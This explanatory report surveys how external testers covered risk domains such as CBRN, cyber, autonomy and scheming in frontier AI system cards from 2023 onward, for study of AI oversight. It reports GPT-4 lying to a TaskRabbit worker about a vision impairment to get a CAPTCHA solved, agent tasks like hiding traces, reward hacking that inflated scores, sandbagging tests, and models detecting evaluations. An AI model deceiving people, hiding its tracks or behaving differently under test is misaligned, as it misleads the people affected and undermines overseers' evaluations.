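# Which risk domains external testers covered in frontier AI system cards, 2023 to 2025

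## System cards, outside testers and how coverage is counted

A system card is a public report, usually released with the model, in which an AI developer describes how it tested the model for safety and what it found. The format grew out of the model card, a short document that researchers proposed in 2018 to tell users what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta later argued for documenting the whole system, because risk arises in the finished product, with its data and software, and not in the model alone. Developers use different names for these reports, so "system card" here also includes model cards, technical reports and safety-framework reports that do the same job.

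Anthropic's (2025) system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports on safety tests before release, the models' handling of requests that break Anthropic's usage rules, "reward hacking" (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task), and safety when a model writes code or operates a computer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) notes that people choosing a model commonly rely on such reports instead of running their own tests, partly because using reported results takes no computing power.

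The developer writes the system card and decides what to include about outside tests. An external tester is any person or organisation outside the company that examines the model, paid or not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a survey of outside assessment that also proposes reforms to it, reports that such testers almost always work under confidential contracts that the two sides negotiate case by case. It also found that cards often mention outside testers only in general terms, and that Google DeepMind frequently refers to third-party assessment without naming anyone. OpenAI reviews and approves what its testers publish. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* carries a notice that the company offers the document "for transparency and informational purposes". That description fits system cards in general, which are useful disclosures by an interested party but not audits.

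### The seven risk domains

Tests differ first in the harm they look for. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tests in this domain with a set of virology questions. A cyber test might put the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, to see whether it can break in. Autonomy is a model's ability to act for long periods without people, which includes copying itself and automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, measures autonomy with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

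Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the model's developer or user did not intend. Apollo Research, which specialises in this domain, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by letting it understand that high scores might block its release, then checking whether it got answers wrong on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse. Testers try to get past them, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model answer a request it should refuse. To test persuasion, they might measure how far a chat with the model shifts people's views on a political question. Societal and user harms include biased output, leaks of private data and emotional dependence on a chatbot.

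The count depends on how safeguards are separated from the other domains. Testing whether a model can help someone make a toxin falls under CBRN, while testing whether its filters stop that help from reaching a user falls under safeguards. The same outside tester can work on both. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, as testing OpenAI's GPT-5 for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and for safeguards.

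### What outside testers do

"External testing" covers different activities, which support different conclusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) lists three forms: independent evaluations, methodology reviews, and probing by subject-matter experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), published by an industry body of leading developers, sorts the work by purpose: confirmation (checking the developer's own tests and reasoning), robustness (examining the safety claims by different methods) and supplementation (lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks).

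A model evaluation is a structured set of tasks that testers score the same way each time. In an independent evaluation, the outside team chooses the methods, so it counts as a robustness exercise in the Forum's terms. A success is fairly strong evidence of a capability because the model completed the task, but someone still has to check how it did so. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, which fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disallowed successes that came from reward hacking.

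A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because a model may fail for lack of ability or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber range test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. Such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and no independent evaluation can establish the upper limit by itself.

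Red teaming is an open-ended search for harmful behaviour. Safeguard testing is the narrower task of trying to get past a model's protections, which is mostly what OpenAI means by "red teaming". Both can prove that a weakness exists. UK AISI's experts, for example, found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to give forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. But these methods cannot rule out further weaknesses, because the results depend on the attackers' skill and patience. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may come to light only after release.

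OpenAI used expert probing for GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent. It gave biology experts a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, and asked them to work through their own scenarios from start to finish. The experts then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This method draws on practical judgement that a fixed question set would miss, but the score for novices is the experts' estimate, and measuring what novices gain would require a test in which novices use the model.

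In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's tests and reasoning without running tests of their own. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. The worry was that a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous, so OpenAI did that retraining itself, as a worst case. It asked outsiders to criticise the method over several weeks, because few groups outside the big developers have the equipment to repeat the work, and it changed the final procedure in response to their comments. Reviewers can notice when a test measures the wrong thing, such as a bioweapons test that really measures knowledge of textbook microbiology, but outsiders have to rerun a test to catch mistakes in how the developer ran it. The Forum lists such replication separately, along with "holistic review" of the whole argument from test results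 to the decision to release.

Supplementation is the hardest to count. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and Faculty beside various biology tests in an Anthropic card, but an organization listed this way may have run the test or only written it. If an outsider wrote the questions and the developer ran them, the test counts as the developer's own, because no outsider examined the model.

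### The six coverage marks

A coverage mark is a short code for who tested a domain, according to the system card. If more than one mark fits, the one highest in this table applies.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Named | An outsider tested the model before release, and the developer names that outsider |
| Unnamed | Outsiders tested the model before release, but the developer does not name them |
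| After | An outsider tested the model only after release |
| Review | Outsiders checked the developer's tests or reasoning and ran none of their own |
| Developer | The developer reports its own tests and no outside work |
| Not reported | The card has nothing on tests in this domain |

Suppose an invented developer publishes a card with these four sentences:

> Before launch, Alder Biosecurity ran its own virology test on an early version of the model, and external experts tested whether the model would help with hacking. The Quill Institute examined whether the model hides its aims. We measured how long the model can work alone, and two academics reviewed our method. Our staff tested the filters.

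| Domain | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Named | The card gives both the tester and the timing |
| Cyber | Unnamed | "External experts" could be anyone |
| Autonomy | Review | The academics read about the test and ran none |
| Scheming | Named or After | The card gives a tester but no date |
| Safeguards | Developer | Only the company's staff tested the filters |
| Persuasion | Not reported | No sentence touches it |
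| Societal and user harms | Not reported | No sentence touches it |

The system card's date has to determine how the Quill Institute's scheming test is coded. If the developer published the card on launch day, the test had already happened, and scheming is coded Named. If the card came out three weeks after launch, the institute could have run the test during those weeks, so scheming is coded After, the more cautious reading.

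### Missing, secret and thin tests

A card that does not report a test does not prove that no test took place. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for fuller reporting, warns of "file-drawer" risks, where results go unpublished, and proposes that evaluators disclose any tests on earlier versions of a model that they had left out. Cards can also omit outside testers' access to models. In July 2026 the UK Parliament heard that UK AISI already receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. If a developer does not name its testers, readers cannot learn about this access from the card.

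The US government and AI companies sometimes deliberately limit what is published about model evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (August 2026) described a new federal scheme for voluntary model evaluations whose details only the participating companies would see. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish.

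Developers have serious reasons for withholding some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts such reasons in principle but concludes that they fall far short of explaining all the gaps. One partial remedy is for an outsider to read the full text and confirm that the redactions are justified, as METR has done for Anthropic.

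Even a Named mark can reflect very little testing. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside groups. Only 7 stated what access, computing power or time the testers had, and only 3 gave details of conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organisers chose the testers. Dates can also mislead. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen cautions that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of testing.

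### Why access changes what a mark is worth

Two developers can get the same mark for a domain even if one let its tester examine the model's internals and the other only let its tester prompt the model for four days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to the model.

With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs. Sometimes they can also read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They may also get a helpful-only version of the model, or one with its filters off. This access is enough to find many dangerous abilities and jailbreaks. But testers can't try every possible prompt, and the method is unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

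Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. Testers can use the probabilities to estimate how often a behaviour would occur without waiting for it to appear in samples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. White-box access exposes all the internal workings, so testers can search the model's internal activity for signs of deception and find behaviours that prompting misses. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not release.

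One paper combines depth of access, information and time into three access levels, and links these to the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
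| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that hinge on the results |

Actual tests have often been shorter than the 20 business days set for even the lowest access level. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access any outside tester had to GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. Some of those testers did get deeper access, through a helpful-only model or one with its filters off.

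The terms for testers' access are not settled either. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies seeing the chain of thought as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* also puts helpful-only models and fine-tuning in a separate class, "outside-the-box". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt one shared set of terms. Until they do, readers need to check what "grey-box" means in each system card that uses it.

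Depth of access matters most in tests for scheming. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests for deception are becoming less useful because models increasingly detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. In Apollo's own test of GPT-5.5, the model kept answering correctly when high scores might have blocked its release, but its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the comparison runs. A tester who saw only the answers would have reported the reassuring result without the evidence that the model suspected a test.

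## March to November 2023: Expert red teaming across many harms and a first test of autonomy

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month. By the model's release in March 2023, it had engaged more than 50. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists their main fields as fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), industry trust and safety, disinformation and misinformation, chemistry, biorisk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose these areas partly because earlier models had caused problems there and partly because users were interested in them.

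The experts red teamed GPT-4 over several rounds while OpenAI added protections. They tested "GPT-4-early", which had few safety measures, and earlier versions of "GPT-4-launch", the version released to the public. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests of GPT-4-launch on March 10, days before release. Most of the outside findings therefore describe a model with weaker protections than the released one, so they are better evidence of what GPT-4 could do than of what an ordinary user could get it to do.

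### Outside experts and the twelve risk categories

The card divides GPT-4's risks into twelve categories. OpenAI lists the fields it recruited outside experts from, but an economist, for example, may not have tested economic risks. The table therefore separates the categories where OpenAI credits findings to outsiders from those where it only recruited someone with relevant expertise.

| Risk category | Outside experts' part, according to the card |
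|---|---|
| Hallucinations (false statements made with confidence) | None; OpenAI used automatic and human ratings |
| Harmful content | Trust and safety experts recruited, no finding credited to them |
| Bias and unequal quality of service | Fairness experts recruited, no finding credited to them |
| Disinformation and influence operations | Red teamers' findings |
| Weapons proliferation | Red teamers' findings in four areas: nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical |
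| Privacy | None |
| Cybersecurity | Findings from contracted outside experts |
| Risky emergent behaviours | Findings from the Alignment Research Center |
| Interactions with other systems | Red teamers' findings, with a chemistry example |
| Economic impacts | Economists recruited, no finding credited to them |
| Acceleration of AI development | Forecasters judged the release plan, not the model |
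| Overreliance by users | Human-computer interaction experts recruited, no finding credited to them |

The card clearly credits external testers in five of the twelve categories, and these five mostly concern misuse and security. No category was specific to law, education or healthcare. Experts in those fields may well have contributed to the sections on bias or harmful content, but the card does not attribute those results to anyone.

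To test weapons risks, the red teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. It could also criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials and suggest companies more likely to break US export rules. But its answers were often vague or impractical, long answers contained more mistakes, and the red teamers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. OpenAI does not report how many questions or participants there were, so it is unclear whether savings of several hours were typical.

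The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities if the code was short enough to fit in its input, but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was better at phishing when given background on the target. On disinformation, OpenAI concluded from the red teaming that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor.

In the most concrete example, which concerned chemistry, a red teamer connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a web search, a chemical synthesis planner and a tool that checked whether a compound was for sale. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that a customer could buy. When the red teamer tried to order one, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, yet the compound arrived at the red teamer's home. OpenAI could not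 say whether the supplier had recognised an academic customer or made an error. The same procedure might find substitutes for a dangerous compound, a risk that testing the model without tools would have missed.

The experts OpenAI recruited varied much more by profession than by country or language. OpenAI chose them for their research or experience in the listed areas, which favoured people with higher education or industry careers, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that this probably affected how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It adds that its recruitment method probably gave extra weight to the dangers that academics and AI companies already worried about most. OpenAI also built and tested its protections mostly in English and from a US point of view.

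### The Alignment Research Center's replication test

The card ties only one outside organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), to a particular test. ARC is a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the separate nonprofit METR, according to the forum page *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4 so that it could look for power-seeking, meaning the pursuit of resources and influence because they help with almost any goal. ARC studied one form of power-seeking by testing whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

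A language model only produces text, so ARC gave GPT-4 a way to act by placing it inside a simple program that ran in a loop and let the model reason in writing, execute code and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether such a program, starting on a rented cloud server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

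OpenAI lists some of the tasks that ARC tried:

- running a phishing attack against a particular person
- installing a freely available language model on another server
- drawing up a sound overall plan and spotting the main weaknesses in its own situation
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people through services such as TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to do simple tasks

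In a famous episode from the last of these, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether the customer was a robot. When the testers prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model deceived the worker while pursuing the task that ARC had given it. The card presents the episode as an illustration and does not report how often the model lied or how much help it had. ARC Evals later wrote in *ARC Evals new report* that the excerpt had attracted more attention than the team expected.

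ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown "in the wild". OpenAI was a little more cautious in its summary, writing that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of doing so on its own.

OpenAI explains in the card why this result, from its only outside test of autonomy, was preliminary. ARC did not have the final model, which could handle longer inputs and in some cases solved problems better. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the versions ARC tested. ARC also could not fine-tune the model for the tasks. OpenAI writes that reliably judging the risk from GPT-4-launch would require ARC to test the deployed version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released the model before this was done.

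ARC Evals later filled the first gap with *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The paper defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. The team tested several language-model agents on 12 tasks, from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. The gap had mattered, because GPT-4-launch completed three more tasks than GPT-4-early. The team still thought it highly unlikely that casual users without fine-tuning could get these versions of GPT-4 or Claude close to the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, though better prompting and supporting software made a significant difference. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* reports that a programmer reproduced results from the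 paper with a separately written agent. That gives some reassurance about the method, although the fine-tuning gap remained.

### Claude 2 and the limits of a pilot

Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023. Its launch post, *Claude 2*, describes an internal red-teaming evaluation that scored models on a large set of harmful prompts, but doesn't cover external testing. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* states that ARC had evaluated the company's systems for dangerous capabilities such as accumulating resources, making copies of themselves and becoming hard to shut down. It also mentions a contract with an unnamed third party to test for misuse relevant to national security.

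Neither statement specifies a model or gives a result. Anthropic shared Claude 2 with ARC's evaluators in the first half of 2023, before the release, so the autonomy test counts as Named. Anthropic disclosed much less than OpenAI, whose account lets readers see the tasks and judge the weaknesses.

Anthropic disclosed more about its biology testing. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on July 26, describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts and the company first decided which information was dangerous, how someone might combine it to cause harm, and how accurate it would have to be, because an attacker usually needs many correct pieces in sequence to make a weapon. The experts then learned to jailbreak the model and probed it through a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic used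 on its public products. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests during the project.

The model sometimes produced detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, infrequently in most of the areas studied but more often in others. Larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that models without protections could speed up a malicious user's work compared with the internet alone, and might let them do things they could not otherwise do. It thought both effects were probably small at the time but growing fairly fast, and worried that the danger could become real within two or three years. Changing the training and filtering the model's output reduced harmful answers.

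This warning is stronger than OpenAI's, but it is hard to check. Anthropic withheld the details as highly sensitive, and it still wanted to run an experiment measuring how much faster people work with the model than with a search engine. The forecast therefore seems to rest largely on the judgement of unnamed experts. Anthropic also identifies the system only as "our model" in the post. The six months ended about two weeks after Claude 2 came out, so the experts probably tested Claude 2 or something close to it.

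In November Anthropic released Claude 2.1 with a short supplement instead of a new model card. The *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* explains that the company had not trained a new base model and adds a few updated honesty evaluations.

How much weight can the ARC tests of GPT-4 and Claude bear? The evaluators themselves later answered that they should not count as audits. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, a statement that was online by May 2024, METR described them as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve" or as research collaborations, which did not provide meaningful oversight. It gave these reasons:

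- The work took place under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.
- Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release a model.
- METR lacked the access that a proper evaluation required. For GPT-4 it pointed to the same gaps that OpenAI's card had admitted.

The confidentiality matters most for readers of system cards, because evaluators who found something alarming would have depended on the company to publish it. METR said its priority was to develop the science of evaluation, for which it did not need to be an auditor, and that it would like formal arrangements with guaranteed access. It did not complain of having been misled. In 2023, *ARC Evals new report* described "public partnerships" with both companies, while calling the methods a pilot study. These partnerships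 were not an established check on releases, though an outsider could easily have taken them for one, and by May 2024 such tests had lapsed.

### Llama 2 and the mixed red team

A week after Claude 2's release, Meta released Llama 2 with downloadable weights. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes red teaming by more than 350 people, including Meta employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Among them were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, civil rights and ethics. The paper does not say how many people came from outside Meta or which areas those outsiders covered, so the total is not comparable with OpenAI's 50 outside experts.

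Meta's categories were also more everyday than OpenAI's. In its instructions for the people who created its safety training data, Meta sorted harmful requests into three groups: criminal activities such as terrorism and theft, hateful or harmful activities such as defamation and self-harm, and unqualified advice on subjects like medicine and finance. It also asked them to vary the style of attack, for example with role play, misspellings, false premises or languages other than English. Meta tested whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called the findings marginal. The paper reports no test of whether Llama 2 could replicate itself.

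Meta used public benchmarks to measure truthfulness, toxicity and bias before safety training. The largest Llama 2 model gave truthful and informative answers to about 50% of the questions in one benchmark, slightly more than the largest Llama 1 model. But it produced toxic text more often (24.6% against 21.8%). Meta ran these outside benchmarks itself, so they count as Developer testing.

### The White House commitments

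On July 21, 2023, three days after Llama 2's release, the White House announced a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) records. They promised both internal and external red teaming. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), names five areas that should get significant attention:

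- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to design or acquire
- cyber capabilities, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The list closely resembles what outsiders had examined in GPT-4, including the copying test that ARC had tried a few months earlier. It omits persuasion, scheming and nuclear weapons, although GPT-4's red teamers had covered nuclear weapons.

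The companies promised to draw on "independent domain experts", but did not promise that outsiders would cover each of the five areas. The White House announcement, which analysts at the think tank CNAS (2023) annotated, said that independent experts would carry out the testing "in part". The companies also agreed to publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to disclose, and they did not have to name their testers.

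The commitments also applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models. Llama 2 was also out by then, so it was not covered either. The companies were promising to do for future models roughly what OpenAI had already done, incompletely, for GPT-4.

### GPT-4V and inherited assessments

OpenAI's next card covers GPT-4's new ability to read images. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), dated September 25, focuses on six areas where outside red teamers had given especially useful feedback: scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotyping and unfounded inferences about people, disinformation, hateful content, and weaknesses specific to images.

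Some findings would have been hard to get without specialists. Red teamers with medical training noticed that the model could confuse left and right in a scan, because scans are conventionally viewed as if facing the patient. A doctor who makes that mistake may treat the wrong side of the body. Other testers found that the model misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures. It usually refused to write about a well-known hate group when the user named it, but users could get around the refusal with lesser-known names or symbols.

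OpenAI also ran its own tests of whether the model would identify people in photographs, whether it could work out where a picture was taken or solve CAPTCHAs, and whether users could evade its refusals by putting a forbidden request in a screenshot.

OpenAI also ran a trial with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. Nearly 200 of its users tried the model between March and early August 2023, and the group had grown to 16,000 by September. They reported errors that the model stated confidently, such as a menu item that did not exist. The trial was as much product development as safety testing, but one of its main goals was to inform how OpenAI could release the model responsibly, and false descriptions could hurt the people testing it.

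The GPT-4V system card says in a footnote that the model "inherits the assessment" of GPT-4 for CBRN, weapons development, interaction with other systems and self-replication, because image input does not meaningfully change what it can do in these areas. This is debatable for self-replication. The version of GPT-4 that ARC tested had needed to hire a human to get past a CAPTCHA, and the GPT-4V card warns that a model able to solve such puzzles could use systems intended for humans. Image input removes at least one of the obstacles in ARC's test. That might not have changed the overall result, but OpenAI carried over a conclusion that the GPT-4 card had called preliminary, and the GPT-4V card reports no new outside test to support it.

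### Coverage marks for the period

Several marks below required judgement. The GPT-4V card names 25 red teamers but does not say who tested what. A name counts here only if the developer connects it with a domain, so Be My Eyes counts as Named for societal and user harms, while the red teamers count as Unnamed in other domains. ARC's test of GPT-4 counts towards autonomy, not scheming, because the deception served the task ARC had set.

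The marks for Claude 2 draw on Anthropic's launch post and its separate accounts of outside work. The biology experts jailbroke the model to find out what it knew, so their work counts as a CBRN test and safeguards stays marked "Developer". For Llama 2, outsiders took part in the general red teaming, which covers safeguards and societal harms. Meta does not show that any outsider was involved in the specialised domains, so these get the more cautious mark, "Developer". "Carried over" means OpenAI relied on its assessment of GPT-4.

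| Domain | GPT-4 (March) | Claude 2 (July) | Llama 2 (July) | GPT-4V (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Unnamed | Unnamed | Developer | Not reported (carried over) |
| Cyber | Unnamed | Not reported | Developer | Developer |
| Autonomy | Named | Named | Not reported | Not reported (carried over) |
| Scheming | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Safeguards | Unnamed | Developer | Unnamed | Unnamed |
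| Persuasion | Unnamed | Not reported | Developer | Unnamed |
| Societal and user harms | Unnamed | Developer | Unnamed | Named |

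## December 2023 to May 2024: Many red teamers, few organised tests before release

Google chose outside testers for its Gemini 1.0 models partly from the list of risks in the White House commitments. It also drew on the US Executive Order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. Google announced Gemini 1.0 that December and released Ultra, the largest version, in February 2024. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), which Google later revised to cover Ultra, lists these areas for a "small set" of independent groups:

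- autonomous replication
- CBRN risks
- cyber capabilities and cybersecurity
- societal risks, including stereotyping and unequal treatment, neutrality, factual accuracy, robustness and hazardous information

### Gemini 1.0 and 1.5: wide coverage, unnamed groups

Google was the only developer in these six months to report that outsiders had examined autonomy before release. It did not name the groups and gave them fairly shallow access. For several weeks they had black-box access to a safety-trained version of Ultra from December 2023, and no outsider received the model as it was before safety training. Safety filters were on by default. Groups that used the programming interface could turn some of them down or off, but Google wanted most of the testing done with filters on so that the results would reflect what ordinary users would see.

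The groups designed their own methods and wrote their reports without Google, which passed the results to its developers and governance bodies. The *Gemini* report includes none of their findings, but it summarises Google's own tests of dangerous capabilities. Ultra solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with ones that needed longer planning. Agents built on the models were not close to succeeding at most tasks related to self-replication. Outside testers also examined self-replication, but readers cannot tell whether they agreed with Google. In one-to-one conversations, the models sometimes deceived or influenced human participants, though results were mixed overall.

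Google also used outsiders in less specialised ways. It collected feedback on Gemini Advanced, the product built on Ultra, from 120 "power users", influencers and thought leaders, and had a vendor recruit another 50 power users. Much of the feedback was about the product's personality, coding and general usefulness. A partner agency supplied security testers, who tried jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads). In a separate exercise, Google staff and outside experts played attackers of varying skill and found that simple jailbreaks could make early versions comply with requests involving violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. This is the closest thing to a published external finding on Gemini 1.0, though Google does not separate the outside experts' contribution from its staff's.

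Google disclosed more about external testing in its Gemini 1.5 report. It paid outside groups from universities, civil society and business to test a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks, covering societal, cyber and CBRN risks. This time, testers could turn the safety filters down or off. Some worked full time and others one to three days a week, and their methods included both manual probing and automated tests with numerical results. Google summarised some of the results but still did not name the groups. Testers still had only black-box access and could not fine-tune the model.

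### Claude 3: consultants, advisors and policy testers

Anthropic released Claude 3 on March 4, 2024. AIwire (2024) reported that the new models had more knowledge of biology and cybersecurity and were more autonomous than their predecessors, but remained at "AI Safety Level 2". The levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching precautions to a model's dangers. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 had reached level 3 using a version of Opus, the largest model, that refused fewer requests.

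Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* covers three possible sources of catastrophic risk, but it is hard to tell what people outside the company contributed to assessing any of them.

In biology, Anthropic compared people who answered harmful questions with Claude's help to people who had only Google. People using a version without safeguards were slightly more accurate than the Google group and took less time, while those using the safeguarded version did no better than the Google group. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold and added that "our expert consultants agreed".

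In cybersecurity, Opus scored 30% on one test of finding vulnerabilities, enough to prompt a closer look. "Expert advisors" read the transcripts and were not worried, because the model had needed substantial hints and the test assumed that an attacker had already reached the last difficult step. The work of these consultants and advisors would count as a methodology review if they came from outside the company, but Anthropic does not identify them or say where they worked.

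Anthropic reports no outside involvement in its autonomy tests. It gave Opus five tasks, such as writing a simple self-spreading program and building a copy of Anthropic's own service that would steal customers' access keys. Opus failed at least three of them, though it passed a simplified version of the copycat task. The Alignment Research Center had examined autonomy for Claude 2, so outside coverage of this domain declined.

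Anthropic clearly credits outsiders only for testing against its usage policy. "Internal and external human testers" explored more than a dozen categories of forbidden use, and Anthropic incorporated the results into its protections but did not publish them separately.

Anthropic reported no test for scheming, but a routine memory test produced a relevant result. The company had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings among documents on programming and start-ups. When asked to find it, Opus said that somebody might have inserted it as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

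### GPT-4o: four phases of red teaming

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with text output only. It began rolling out voice, the main new feature, to a small group of users at the end of July. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, almost three months after the text release, and mostly covers speech.

More than 100 outside red teamers worked on the model between early March and late June. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, which went some way towards correcting the Western, English-speaking tilt that OpenAI had admitted in GPT-4's red team. The work had four phases:

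| Phase | Red teamers | Version tested | Form of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development, with audio and text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety measures, now also accepting images | Single and longer exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Candidates for release with better safety measures, now also producing images | Longer exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, taking audio and video and answering in speech | Live conversation in the iPhone app |

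OpenAI asked the red teamers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and put pressure on the protections as it built them. They covered:

- sexual content, violence and self-harm
- misinformation and disinformation
- bias, and unfounded guesses about people's characteristics
- private information, and identifying or locating people
- the model's reading of emotions, and users treating it as human
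- fraud and impersonation
- copyright
- scientific ability
- behaviour in different languages

Some of what the red teamers found would be hard to get from a test designed in advance. They got the model to repeat falsehoods and invent conspiracy theories aloud, and worried that an emotional delivery might make these more convincing than text. They noticed it speaking foreign languages in a non-native accent. Red teamers and OpenAI's own staff also found anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions could weaken the model's protections. In early tests, some users spoke as if they had formed a bond with the model ("This is our last day together"). OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to study how such attachments develop over time.

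OpenAI also used the red-teaming data to build several scored tests. One of the voice tests in the card measures whether the model refuses to identify a person by their voice. An early version of the model refused correctly 83% of the time, and the released version did so 98% of the time.

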